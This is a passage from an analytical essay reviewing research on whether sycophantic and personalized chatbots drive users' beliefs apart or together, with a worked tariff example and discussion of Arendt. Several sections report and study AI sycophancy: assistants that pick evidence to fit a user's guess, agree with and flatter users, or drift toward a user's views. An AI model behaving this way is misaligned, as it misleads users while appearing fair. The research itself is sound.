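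The bicycle tariff illustrates both results. Suppose Ann and Ben both give a 50% probability to the claim that the tariff raised total employment, but Ann has a hunch that it is true and Ben has a hunch that it is false. As in the earlier example, a finding has a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. Each tells the assistant their hunch and asks for nine findings. A sycophantic assistant gives Ann the mix that a true claim would produce, typically six favourable findings and three unfavourable. Her odds become 2⁶ × (½)³ = 8 to 1, or 89%. Ben gets the opposite mix and ends at 11%. Their average is still 50%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change. If the claim is false, an unbiased assistant would typically have given both of them three favourable findings and six unfavourable, and both would have ended at 11%.

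Ann sees three findings that go against her hunch, so the assistant looks fair to her. As with the six findings, the argument depends on users not knowing how the assistant chose its evidence. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model of an ideally rational user. In it, the assistant approves the user's idea, which encourages the user to propose a bolder version. The assistant approves that too, and the user's confidence keeps rising.

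Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a variant of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told GPT-5.1 their current guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They received a new sequence between rounds. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which fits the real rule but contradicts the guess.

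| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose evidence, had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. A fifth version, told to make users feel intelligent and correct, did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 11.8% of its users finding the rule. In both this study and the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the choice of evidence affected belief more than praise did.

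The difference in success between the confirming and contradicting chatbots in the table could be due to chance, but the fivefold difference between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is far too large for that. Even with random sequences, about 70% of people failed to find the rule, though most of them had at least learned to doubt their wrong answer. Users of the ordinary chatbot grew slightly more confident, even though almost all of them were wrong.

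A puzzle that takes about five minutes is very different from politics. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker in politics, because people hold political beliefs more firmly, or stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

### One-sided questions

Users can also slant the evidence themselves through the questions they ask, as Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found in an experiment. Their paper, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, analyses 263 people across two studies that share some participants, while Eurasia Review's *Chatbots Tell People What They Want To Hear* gives a total of 272.

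In the first study, 115 Americans researched universal healthcare, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. They used a conventional search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents, split roughly evenly between supporting and opposing views, and the chatbots had instructions to stay neutral.

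Among chatbot users, the share of queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share against it by 15 percentage points, or 16 with source links, compared with 1.5 points among search engine users. In an example from Eurasia Review, people type keywords into a search engine but may ask a chatbot "What are the benefits of universal health care?" and get a summary that contains only benefits.

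Yet average attitudes barely changed, moving less than 0.1 points on a six-point scale in every group, and people's essays were equally one-sided whichever system they had used. Chatbot users did respond in a more partisan way to two new articles at the end. They agreed with the article on their own side about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one, compared with a gap of 0.8 for search-engine users. Eurasia Review reports that chatbot users became more invested in their original ideas, but the study's evidence for this is their reactions to the articles, not a change in opinion.

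The second study added 148 people who used chatbots biased either toward or against their views. The excess of favourable queries was 43 percentage points with an agreeing chatbot, compared with 16 with a neutral one. The agreeing chatbot also moved people's attitudes 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, but the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Rathje and colleagues later found a clear effect in the same direction with more than ten times as many people. A disagreeing chatbot did not lead people to ask more balanced questions. It seemed to make their essays more balanced, but that result was also borderline.

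Participants rated the agreeing chatbot as barely more biased than the neutral one, and the difference could be due to chance. They did notice when a chatbot was biased against their views. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that participants called agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Asking users whether an assistant seems fair is therefore a poor way to find out whether it tailors its conclusions to them.

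The first study also shows that an assistant can treat everyone alike, giving identical answers to identical questions, and still leave people with different facts. Ann might ask how the tariff helped, while Ben asks what it cost. To give them the same facts, the assistant would have to tell Ann about the price rise and Ben about the new jobs without being asked.

### People prefer to hear that they are right

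The experiments give little reason to expect that users who notice a slant will switch to a more critical assistant. Participants in the studies by Rathje and colleagues consistently preferred agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them. In the 2025 preprint of the work on personal quarrels, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that people rated agreeable replies 9% higher in quality than critical ones, both in imagined disputes and in live conversations about their own. The agreeable chatbot left people less willing to apologize, yet they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

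In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let people choose among styles of AI response. A majority picked the sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, mentions that users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that could lead them toward beliefs at odds with reality or actions at odds with their own values.

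A tailored assistant may give people only part of what they want. Someone asking whether a tariff raised prices presumably wants to know the answer and also enjoys hearing that they guessed right. Ratings and repeat visits reflect that enjoyment immediately, but they may never reflect the harm of a wrong belief about tariffs, because the user may never discover the mistake.

### Accurate facts in the user's own terms

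Tailoring can also help people accept a correction. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate how much they believed a political statement about overpopulation, immigration, fuel or inflation. Two-thirds of the statements were false. Participants then saw three other responses and could revise their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from people, while in the treatment group, one came from a chatbot.

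The researchers told the chatbot whether the statement was true. A separate program predicted which news sources and style of argument the participant preferred. The system then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, summarized the relevant material and rewrote it in the predicted style. Of the five layers of an answer, the chatbot could vary the sources and framing but had to keep the central fact the same for everyone.

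Beliefs moved 0.35 points toward the truth in the group with the chatbot and 0.10 points in the group without it. (One table in the paper swaps the two labels, but the text is clear about the direction.) The pattern was similar across demographic groups and before and after the election. So a model can adapt how it presents a fact to different people without making their beliefs diverge.

The experiment cannot show that the adaptation helped, because no group received an accurate chatbot that treated everyone alike. The extra quarter of a point may come entirely from reading accurate information backed by evidence. Beliefs shifted more when replies contained a mix of cues about their sources' political leanings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each reader needs to hear from their own side's outlets. The researchers also gave the chatbot the right answer, an advantage that a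 commercial assistant lacks.

Proma and colleagues also claim that the chatbot led people to follow better-informed sources. After revising their ratings, participants saw six responses and chose three to follow. About 70% followed the chatbot at least once in three rounds, and 54% of those followed it in all three. But a person choosing three of six at random would follow the chatbot half the time, and the reported figures imply that participants followed it in between 49% and 60% of rounds.

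The people they followed were also closer to the truth, with an average error of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. But before averaging, the researchers removed the most accurate choice from each person's list. This removed the chatbot for anyone who followed it, but in the control group it always removed the best-informed human, which makes the remaining humans look worse. Part of the difference may therefore come from this method, so the change in people's own beliefs is the more reliable result.

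Conversations can also reduce some firmly held false beliefs. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues that found chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot can both give evidence against a theory and fit that evidence to the believer's own reasons, so we can't tell from a fall in belief alone whether the evidence or the tailoring mattered.

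Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, studied opinions, which have no correct answer. In December 2024, he had 811 Americans talk to GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. They placed themselves on a seven-point scale from ending all support to giving whatever it takes, and he excluded anyone who started at the midpoint. The only information he gave the chatbot about each participant was their starting position. He instructed it to persuade them to choose the midpoint, using fact-checked arguments that depended on which side they started from.

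On average, the persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than a control chatbot did. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average positions fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. Most people did not change their answer, but Walter could still detect the effect about a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study.

His chatbot gave strong supporters of Ukraine reasons for caution and gave opponents reasons for continuing aid, which brought the two sides closer together. Varying emphasis between users therefore doesn't always divide them. The effect depends on whether the assistant repeats arguments a person has already heard or presents ones they have missed. But the midpoint between two sides is not necessarily the truth, and on a factual question a chatbot with these instructions could make an informed person less accurate.

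Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. Even so, the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group did not grow. If this chatbot mostly offered encouragement, the result fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that validation without one-sided facts has little effect on attitudes. Participants enjoyed and trusted it more than the persuading chatbot, although the persuading chatbot gave them more new information.

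### How much does personalization add to the information?

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, came closer to separating the effect of the information from the effect of the tailoring. He gave participants the same set of arguments about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, but delivered them in three ways. One group talked to GPT-4o, which could respond to each person's concerns. Another talked to a human who earned a dollar for changing the participant's mind. A third read the arguments as a fixed text.

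The text worked at least as well as the chatbot. People in both groups moved significantly toward the middle, while the smaller shift among those who talked to a human could be chance. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another. With around 280 people in each group, the study could have missed a small advantage for tailoring, but the estimated effect was slightly larger for the text.

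People enjoyed talking to the chatbot more and felt that it addressed their concerns better. It was also the only format that made them significantly more likely to say that their opponents shared their moral values, by about 3 points out of 100. Learning something new and trusting the source predicted how far opinions moved, but enjoyment and the feeling that the chatbot had addressed their concerns did not. In the chatbot conversations, opinions moved slightly less toward the middle with each additional argument, perhaps because people who resist get more arguments.

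This experiment is better evidence of how the three formats compare than of whether any of them worked, because it had no untreated group. People who start away from the middle may move toward it when they answer the same question twice, even without treatment. Walter makes a similar point about random changes in explaining why his first experiment needed a control group.

Ghosh and colleagues also conclude from their review that chatbots change minds largely by producing many factual claims, evidence and reasoning. But Proma and colleagues cite several studies in which personalized messages persuaded people more often than general ones. Both can be true if personalization adds modestly to the effect of the information. Some of that added effect could come from attention, because a person may never finish a general article but will read an answer to their own question. Walter's experiment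 would not have detected this, because participants had to read the text and answer a question about it.

Personal information can also change the assistant's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a fixed statement on one of 50 controversial topics or debate the topic with a chatbot that took a position. Some chatbots had access to the participant's personal context. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbots shifted substantially toward the views of the people they were debating. Personalization increased the movement on both sides, and both sides were most likely to change position in turns where participants told personal stories.

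Jiang and colleagues measured stances, so their results do not show that a chatbot would also change its factual claims to match a user's. But they reveal a difficulty with keeping the facts fixed and tailoring the rest, because the details about a user that help a chatbot explain something well also seem to make it more likely to shift toward that user's views. An assistant might first give Ann an accurate answer in terms that suit her, then adopt her view of the tariff ten messages later. A test that checks only the first reply would miss this shift.

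### Months of use with a real memory

Most of these experiments measured people within minutes of a single conversation, but many users return to the same assistant for years. Walter's follow-up shows that one conversation can still have an effect a month later, but it didn't test the effect of hundreds of conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' working paper comes closer to ordinary use, with five studies, 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. In one study, which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks, sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships and made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. That study didn't examine politics or factual knowledge.

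A small slant could have a large effect if it accumulated. Suppose that over several years Ann's assistant shows her 52 favourable findings and 48 unfavourable ones about the tariff, while Ben's shows him the reverse. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. But if every finding were new and independent, and each doubled or halved the odds as before, Ann's four extra favourable findings would raise her odds to 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94%, and Ben's would fall to 6%.

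Real beliefs almost certainly don't build up so neatly. Answers about the same tariff repeat the same few facts, and users also learn about it from friends, newspapers and their own shopping receipts. In the Princeton audit of real accounts, memory sometimes moved an answer away from the user's party, so some shifts would cancel out. But a person who has grown more confident may ask more one-sided questions, which would give the assistant more to agree with and more to store in memory. Short experiments can't show which of these effects is stronger.

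The Princeton researchers compared answers but did not measure what people believed afterwards. A longer study could randomly assign consenting users to keep memory on or off for several months before an election, then test both groups on factual questions with known answers. To show whether Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs were diverging, it would need to report how far their answers differed as well as how many each group got right.

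## Are chatbots drawing the public together or apart?

The leading chatbots currently give similar answers to many political questions, which is a reason to expect them to draw the public together. That could change if supporters of different parties choose different chatbots and each company trains its chatbot on its own users' reactions. Experiments suggest that both can happen, but researchers have only simulated how they might reinforce each other. Most of the evidence concerns what chatbots write, and none of it measures how the beliefs of a whole population change over time.

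### Why a few similar models might bring people together

In *Pro-social media*, the writer Dylan Matthews distinguishes technologies that make people's pictures of reality more different from those that make them more alike. The printing press let rival versions of Christianity spread across 16th-century Europe. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three similar newscasts. Matthews thinks social media works like the printing press and chatbots work like network television.

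He argues that the big models learn from very similar text, and that each behaves much the same way for everyone until the user gives it context. His example is a video of an immigration agent shooting and killing Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. People on X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

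Matthews calls this a provisional theory, and sycophancy is his main reason for doubt. He suspects that a chatbot's answers differ greatly from its usual ones only for a minority of users who have given it a lot of context. In the Princeton audit, memory had only a slight effect, which fits his guess.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* attributes the convergence to how few companies make the models. Training a leading model costs so much that few can afford it, and researchers move between the companies that can. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. People who get an answer from a model may also stop reading a variety of sources. In a Pew Research Center study from March 2025, Google users were half as likely to click a link when an AI summary appeared. The article concedes that people may use the same model for opposite purposes, since it can argue for or against any position.

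In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams makes the stronger claim that social media moved influence from experts to ordinary people and that language models will move some of it back. Roper quotes his commercial reasoning in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* A company that makes its money selling expert-level intelligence has little to gain from partisan or false answers, which would also expose it to legal trouble and damage its reputation. Williams adds that chatbots can succeed where human experts fail, because they stay polite and can answer a sceptic's doubts one at a time with evidence. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he describes his thesis as "highly speculative" and bases it mainly on his own use of chatbots.

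Matthews predicts that people's beliefs will move closer to one another, while Williams predicts that they will move closer to what experts believe. These usually go together, but they can come apart. Suppose one party already agrees with the experts more than the other, and only its supporters trust chatbots. The average belief would then move toward the experts while the gap between the parties grew. (Whether experts ought to have this influence is a separate question.)

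### Burn-Murdoch's test

For his March 2026 Financial Times column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch tested how chatbots respond to people with different political positions. He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policies and beliefs, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as coming from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey.

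Every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them toward the centre-left. On average, this moderating effect remained when the chatbots knew the user's politics, and after he accounted for supporters of different parties preferring different chatbots. The result most relevant to shared facts is that the chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

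The users in these conversations were simulated. According to a critique in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play them and told half of the models what to believe, based on the survey. After each conversation, he calculated the user's new position as a weighted average, with 80% for the original position and 20% for the chatbot's. He cited a persuasion study in Science to support the 20%. According to the critique, that study does not show that an ordinary conversation moves everyone a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position, because its chatbots were instructed to persuade people.

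A short calculation shows how much this formula assumes. Put Ann at 0 and Ben at 10 on a scale from left to right, and suppose a chatbot takes position 4 with both of them:

- Ann moves to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.
- Ben moves to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. A chatbot that took the extreme position 10 with both of them would also shrink the gap to 8, by moving Ann to 2 and leaving Ben at 10. Under this formula, any chatbot that takes the same position with everyone narrows the gap between people, however extreme that position is. A chatbot that repeated each user's view would leave the gap at 10.

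The test is therefore better evidence about the chatbots than about people. It shows that the chatbots hold fairly moderate positions and don't fully adopt a user's politics, even when they know what those politics are. This fits POLI-SHIFT, which found that chatbots shift partway toward a user's stated ideology. The formula also suggests that using different chatbots does little harm as long as the chatbots stay near the middle. If Ann used one at 4 and Ben used one at 6, they would end up 8.4 points apart instead of 8.

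"Extreme" may also be too strong a word for the ends of Burn-Murdoch's scale. The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026) argues that his survey data exaggerated the differences between Democratic and Republican voters, so its leftmost position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the moderation he found consists of moving ordinary Democrats toward the centre. People can also move toward the centre on gun control or taxes without learning any facts.

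### Asking Grok in public

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok's reply is public, so the post's author, its critics and everyone else read the same text. The verdict can therefore become common knowledge, unlike an answer given in a private conversation.

Richard Hanania (2026) describes a preprint in which the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues analysed 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to the AI services Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Republican-leaning accounts were more likely to ask for a check. Accounts on both sides asked more often about Republicans' posts, Republican accounts by 107.5% and Democratic accounts by 83%. Both services were more likely to judge Republicans' posts untrue.

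Hanania takes it as a good sign that Republicans keep consulting a tool that rates them wrong more often than their opponents. But the figures cover only who asks and what the services answer, not whether either party accepts the answers. Some people presumably tag Grok to embarrass an opponent, and they may ignore a reply that goes against them. Users also choose which posts to check, so the results are not a fair measure of how truthful each party is.

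Grok's history is also a test of how far an owner can change a model's politics. The Argument recounts that in 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company reversed many of the changes. Hanania concludes that a company can't force its owner's politics on a model and still have one worth using. However, a New York Times analysis cited by The Argument found that Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy, while its answers on social questions still leaned left. This suggests that an owner can make smaller changes to a model's politics.

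### What advertising could change

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel argue that chatbots' current behaviour is a poor guide to the future. In 2009, Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity. It made money from advertising, so it wanted people to stay longer. Divisive posts held people's attention, so the software promoted them, although Facebook did not intend to polarize anyone.

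Brady and Finkel expect advertising to affect chatbots in a similar way. OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users in early 2026, and within six weeks the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that advertisers don't need to change the answers themselves, because a company that earns more when people stay longer will gradually favour designs that keep them there, including chatbots that agree with users. They also point out that the most hopeful studies used chatbots designed to challenge people with evidence.

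Brady and Finkel's argument is a prediction based on an analogy, without measurements of chatbots before and after ads. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update gives some support to both sides. Chasing users' short-term approval is the kind of mistake Brady and Finkel fear, and OpenAI made it without any ads. But OpenAI then withdrew the update, as we would expect if reputation matters as much as Williams thinks. A fairer test would compare the answers the same model gives to free users with ads and paying users without ads over several years. If the free version became more agreeable, the experiments on individual belief suggest that its users' views would become more extreme in whichever direction they already leaned.

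### Do Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots?

Models could also diverge even if no company tries to please a political side. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. People of different parties choose different models, each company trains its model on feedback from its own users, and the models become more different, which gives people another reason to choose by party.

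The evidence for model sorting comes from a separate experiment by several members of the same team. Its 1,884 American participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later picked one to help them in a task that paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, so paying for correct answers did not stop people from choosing along party lines.

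Participants also returned 71% of the time to a model they had previously preferred, compared with an expected 25% if they had picked at random from four. Some participants saw the models' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Based on the figures that Törnberg and colleagues use in their simulation, the return rate was about 77% with names and 65% without. Brands therefore explain only part of this loyalty, and some of the rest may reflect which answers people thought were better.

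Hanania doubts that politics will have much effect on which chatbots people use. He argues that most people buy whatever is cheap and useful, and gives the example of the Freedom Phone, a $500 device promoted by conservative influencers in 2021 that turned out to be a rebranded Chinese phone normally sold for $119. The experiment is some evidence against him, but its participants weren't choosing a tool for their job or paying for a subscription. Someone who picks a chatbot because it writes good computer code will get its politics as a side effect.

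The sorting in the experiment was also modest. With only two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of about 20 points would give each model an audience split roughly 60/40.

### Training two copies on opposite feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested how partisan feedback changes a model by making two copies of each of three open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained one copy on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from an audience with those proportions reversed.

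1. They selected 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most.
2. The original model wrote eight candidate answers to each question, each choosing one of the survey's options.
3. Fifty simulated users per question compared the candidates. A simulated Democrat preferred the option that was most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one. Simulated Republicans did the same with the views of real Republicans.
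4. Training then made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
5. Both copies answered 160 new questions that also divided the parties. The prompts contained nothing about the user.

The researchers repeated the process five times for each model. On average, the two Qwen copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the new questions, the GPT-OSS copies to 20.6% and the Mistral copies to 12.1%. In every run, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave answers that were more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs for a given model would go the expected way once in 32 attempts.

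Some of the change spread to new topics. When the researchers left a whole subject, such as foreign policy, out of training and then asked about it, the Qwen copies still differed on 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt format. The other two models were less consistent. Mistral's copies moved reliably in the expected political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare.

The researchers chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, to make any effect easy to see. It is far more lopsided than the 60/40 audiences that the choice experiment suggests. The simulated users also agreed with their party more than real people do. If 55% of Democrats choose one of two options, every simulated Democrat prefers it. Gentler training produced much smaller differences of 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The survey questions were mainly about attitudes, so the results don't show that the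 two copies would report different prices or crime rates.

### What happens when the copies share feedback

In a smaller diagnostic test, the researchers replaced some of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. They used the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B and ran each version once.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | New questions on which the copies differed |
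|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from different random samples of the same population, so 3.8% is roughly how much they would differ by chance. The other figures are also uncertain by several points. For example, a run in a related test with the same settings as the first row but different random choices gave 26.9%. But the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large for such variation to explain.

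The table also gives a rough idea of what milder sorting might do. Replacing three quarters of a 90/10 audience with people drawn from an evenly divided population would make it about 60/40. At that level, the copies still differed on 10% of questions, more than twice the rate with full pooling. The difference between fully separate copies grew with more feedback, from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50.

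A company that trains one model on feedback from all its users already pools their views. But Grok's users and Claude's users give feedback to different companies. To pool views across both groups, the companies would have to share that feedback or train toward a common standard. They would also have to decide whose views count and by how much.

### A feedback loop in simulation

No one has observed the full loop in which sorting changes the models and the changed models cause more sorting. Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In every round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position. Each model then moves according to this rule:

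new position = z + 0.05 × (f − z) − 0.01 × z

Here z is the model's current position and f is the average position in its users' feedback. The middle term pulls the model toward its users and the last term pulls it back toward the centre, so the model moves away from the centre only if f is more than 1.2 times z.

Suppose a model starts at 0.05, slightly right of centre, and attracts users whose feedback averages 0.20. Its new position is 0.05 + 0.0075 − 0.0005 = 0.057. This shift attracts slightly more conservative users, who pull the model further right. Even if its audience stopped changing, the model would keep moving until it reached about 0.17. If the company increased the pull toward the centre from 0.01 to 0.05, the model would stop at 0.10.

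In the simulation, small accidental differences at the start grew into large ones, and the models nearly always kept their original order from left to right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from randomly chosen users, most of the divergence disappeared. Pooling all the feedback also suppressed it.

Whether the loop starts depends on how strongly people respond to a model's politics. The choice experiment leaves open whether that response is above or below the tipping point, because it does not show how politically different the models seemed to participants. The main simulation uses a value near the top of the plausible range, and its users ignore price and quality. The researchers did not test whether real people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose between them on that basis. Their work shows that the loop is possible,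 but not that it has started.

Personalization might slow the move to rival chatbots if one model could satisfy both parties by adapting to each user. In an exploratory test with a single run per model, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback labelled with each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to between 19% and 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. People using such a model would share one product but might still read different answers, and the division would be harder to see from outside.

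### What happened with feeds and search engines

People had similar worries about social media and search engines, but studies found weaker effects than many had feared. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced content from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 users for three months around the 2020 US election. The change had no measurable effect on the users' political attitudes. Robertson and colleagues (2023) observed people using Google Search and found that they chose to read more partisan news than Google showed them.

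These findings weaken both sides' arguments about chatbots. If feeds did less to divide people than Brady and Finkel assume, the analogy with feeds is less alarming, but chatbots would also have less damage to undo. From Arse to Elbow notes that polarization between Democrats and Republicans began to increase in the 1970s, long before social media existed.

The comparison has limits because feedback to a chatbot can change the source itself, including its answers on topics that users never rated. A chatbot also gives its user one finished answer, whereas a feed offers many short items that compete for attention. The Facebook experiment changed the feeds of some people while the rest of the country stayed the same, so it could not show what would happen if a technology changed the behaviour of politicians, journalists and everyone's friends at once.

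### Different answers from different countries

Sorting by country may matter more than sorting by party, since people in different countries often use different products and governments pressure the companies that make them. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*, describes a 2025 study that she led at Action for Democratic Society and its fact-checking site Hibrid.info. The team asked ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice 100 questions about Kosovo's independence, the legacy of the Balkan wars, and disputed territories such as Crimea and Cyprus. They asked each question in a new chat so that earlier answers would not influence later ones.

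Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most reliable and often described events in very similar ways, especially on Kosovo and the region. Alice refused or avoided more questions than the other two, and more of its answers had an ideological slant. The researchers also asked three sensitive questions, all in English, from six Western Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers, but Alice sometimes replied in Russian or refused to answer, depending on the country.

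The similarity between ChatGPT and DeepSeek supports Matthews's theory, since the two come from rival countries. A small test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, described by The Argument, also supports it. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave similarly liberal answers to her 15 questions across several languages. But Taiwan is a more sensitive subject for the Chinese government than the Balkans, so questions about it would be a harder test for DeepSeek. Alice shows that a widely used assistant can differ from the others on disputed history. If Russians rely on Alice while Ukrainians rely on ChatGPT, people within each country could agree more about who owns Crimea while the two countries remain as far apart as before.

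## Why might a democracy need citizens to share facts?

In a democracy, people with different interests and values make decisions that bind everyone, including those who voted the other way. Philosophers and social scientists have given several good reasons for citizens to share basic facts and ways of checking them, and for making some facts so public that people can act on them together. The hope that citizens who share facts will agree about policy has much less support.

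### Four kinds of common ground

"Common ground" can mean at least four things, and people can have any one of them without the rest. The bicycle tariff example shows how they differ.

| Kind of common ground | What Ann and Ben share | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The same beliefs | Both think bicycle prices rose by 5%. | Each may assume that the other denies it. |
| Common knowledge | Both learned the figure at a town meeting, saw each other there and trust the speaker. | They may disagree about whether the tariff caused the rise. |
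| The same sources | Both read the trade ministry's review. | Ann may believe it while Ben does not. |
| Agreed methods | Both accept the statistics office's price survey as the way to settle the question. | Until the survey comes out, they may expect opposite results. |

A uniform answer policy directly gives people only a shared source, and only when they ask the same question. Whether they share anything more depends on whether they trust the answer and what they know about the answers other people get.

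### Facts as the basis of opinion

The best-known argument that politics needs shared facts comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), she separates factual truth from the rational truth of mathematics, science and philosophy. If a government burned every geometry book, someone could work out the theorems again. But Soviet history books left out Trotsky's role in the Russian Revolution, and if every other record of it had vanished, no one could have recovered it by reasoning.

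Arendt considers a political opinion more than a preference. To form one about the tariff, Ann would imagine how it looks to a factory worker, a shopkeeper and a cyclist with little money. The more viewpoints she considers, the better her opinion will be. Ben could do the same and still legitimately disagree with her, but both need to be thinking about the same events. "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed," Arendt writes. She worried that people in free countries often deal with unwelcome facts, such as France's collapse in 1940, by treating them as opinions. Ann could likewise avoid answering the point about the price rise by treating it as just Ben's view.

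Arendt also saw truth as a danger to politics. Politics consists of debate, but facts don't depend on anyone's consent, so stating one closes debate. Keeping facts and opinions apart therefore also stops experts from using their knowledge of the facts to settle political questions. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Fake News* (2019) applies this to climate change, arguing that a climate scientist may understand why the planet is warming but has no better claim than anyone else to judge what society should do about it.

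This argument would still allow some tailoring. Arendt lets each generation of historians rearrange the facts from its own perspective, as long as it doesn't change them. She tells a story about the French statesman Georges Clemenceau, who was asked what future historians would say about who was to blame for the First World War. He replied that he didn't know, but that they would not say Belgium invaded Germany. By the same standard, an assistant could vary its emphasis and framing from one user to the next, but not the facts it asserts. However, a historian publishes one book for everybody, and critics can point out what it omits. An assistant could privately show Ann and Ben opposite halves of the evidence on the tariff and still meet this standard, even though emphasis alone can lead them to very different beliefs.

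Her examples are also unusually simple. The recorded price of a bicycle is the kind of fact she had in mind, but the claim that the tariff caused the increase is an estimate that economists may revise. Many of the contested questions people ask assistants are about causes, and her argument gives little reason to treat the answers as beyond dispute.

Arendt also tells a story about a sentry who sounds a false alarm as a joke. The whole town runs to the walls, and the sentry himself runs last. She concludes that it takes strength of character to keep any belief, true or false, that nobody else shares. This suggests that a user may not believe an accurate answer for long if everyone around them has heard something different. It also means that sharing a belief makes it feel true even when it is false.

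### Paying attention to the same things

Shared facts may not help much if people never think about the same subjects. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) worried about the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's phrase for a news package that each reader designs alone. In *Democracy and the Internet*, he argues that a diverse democracy needs people to come across material they did not choose and most citizens to have some experiences in common.

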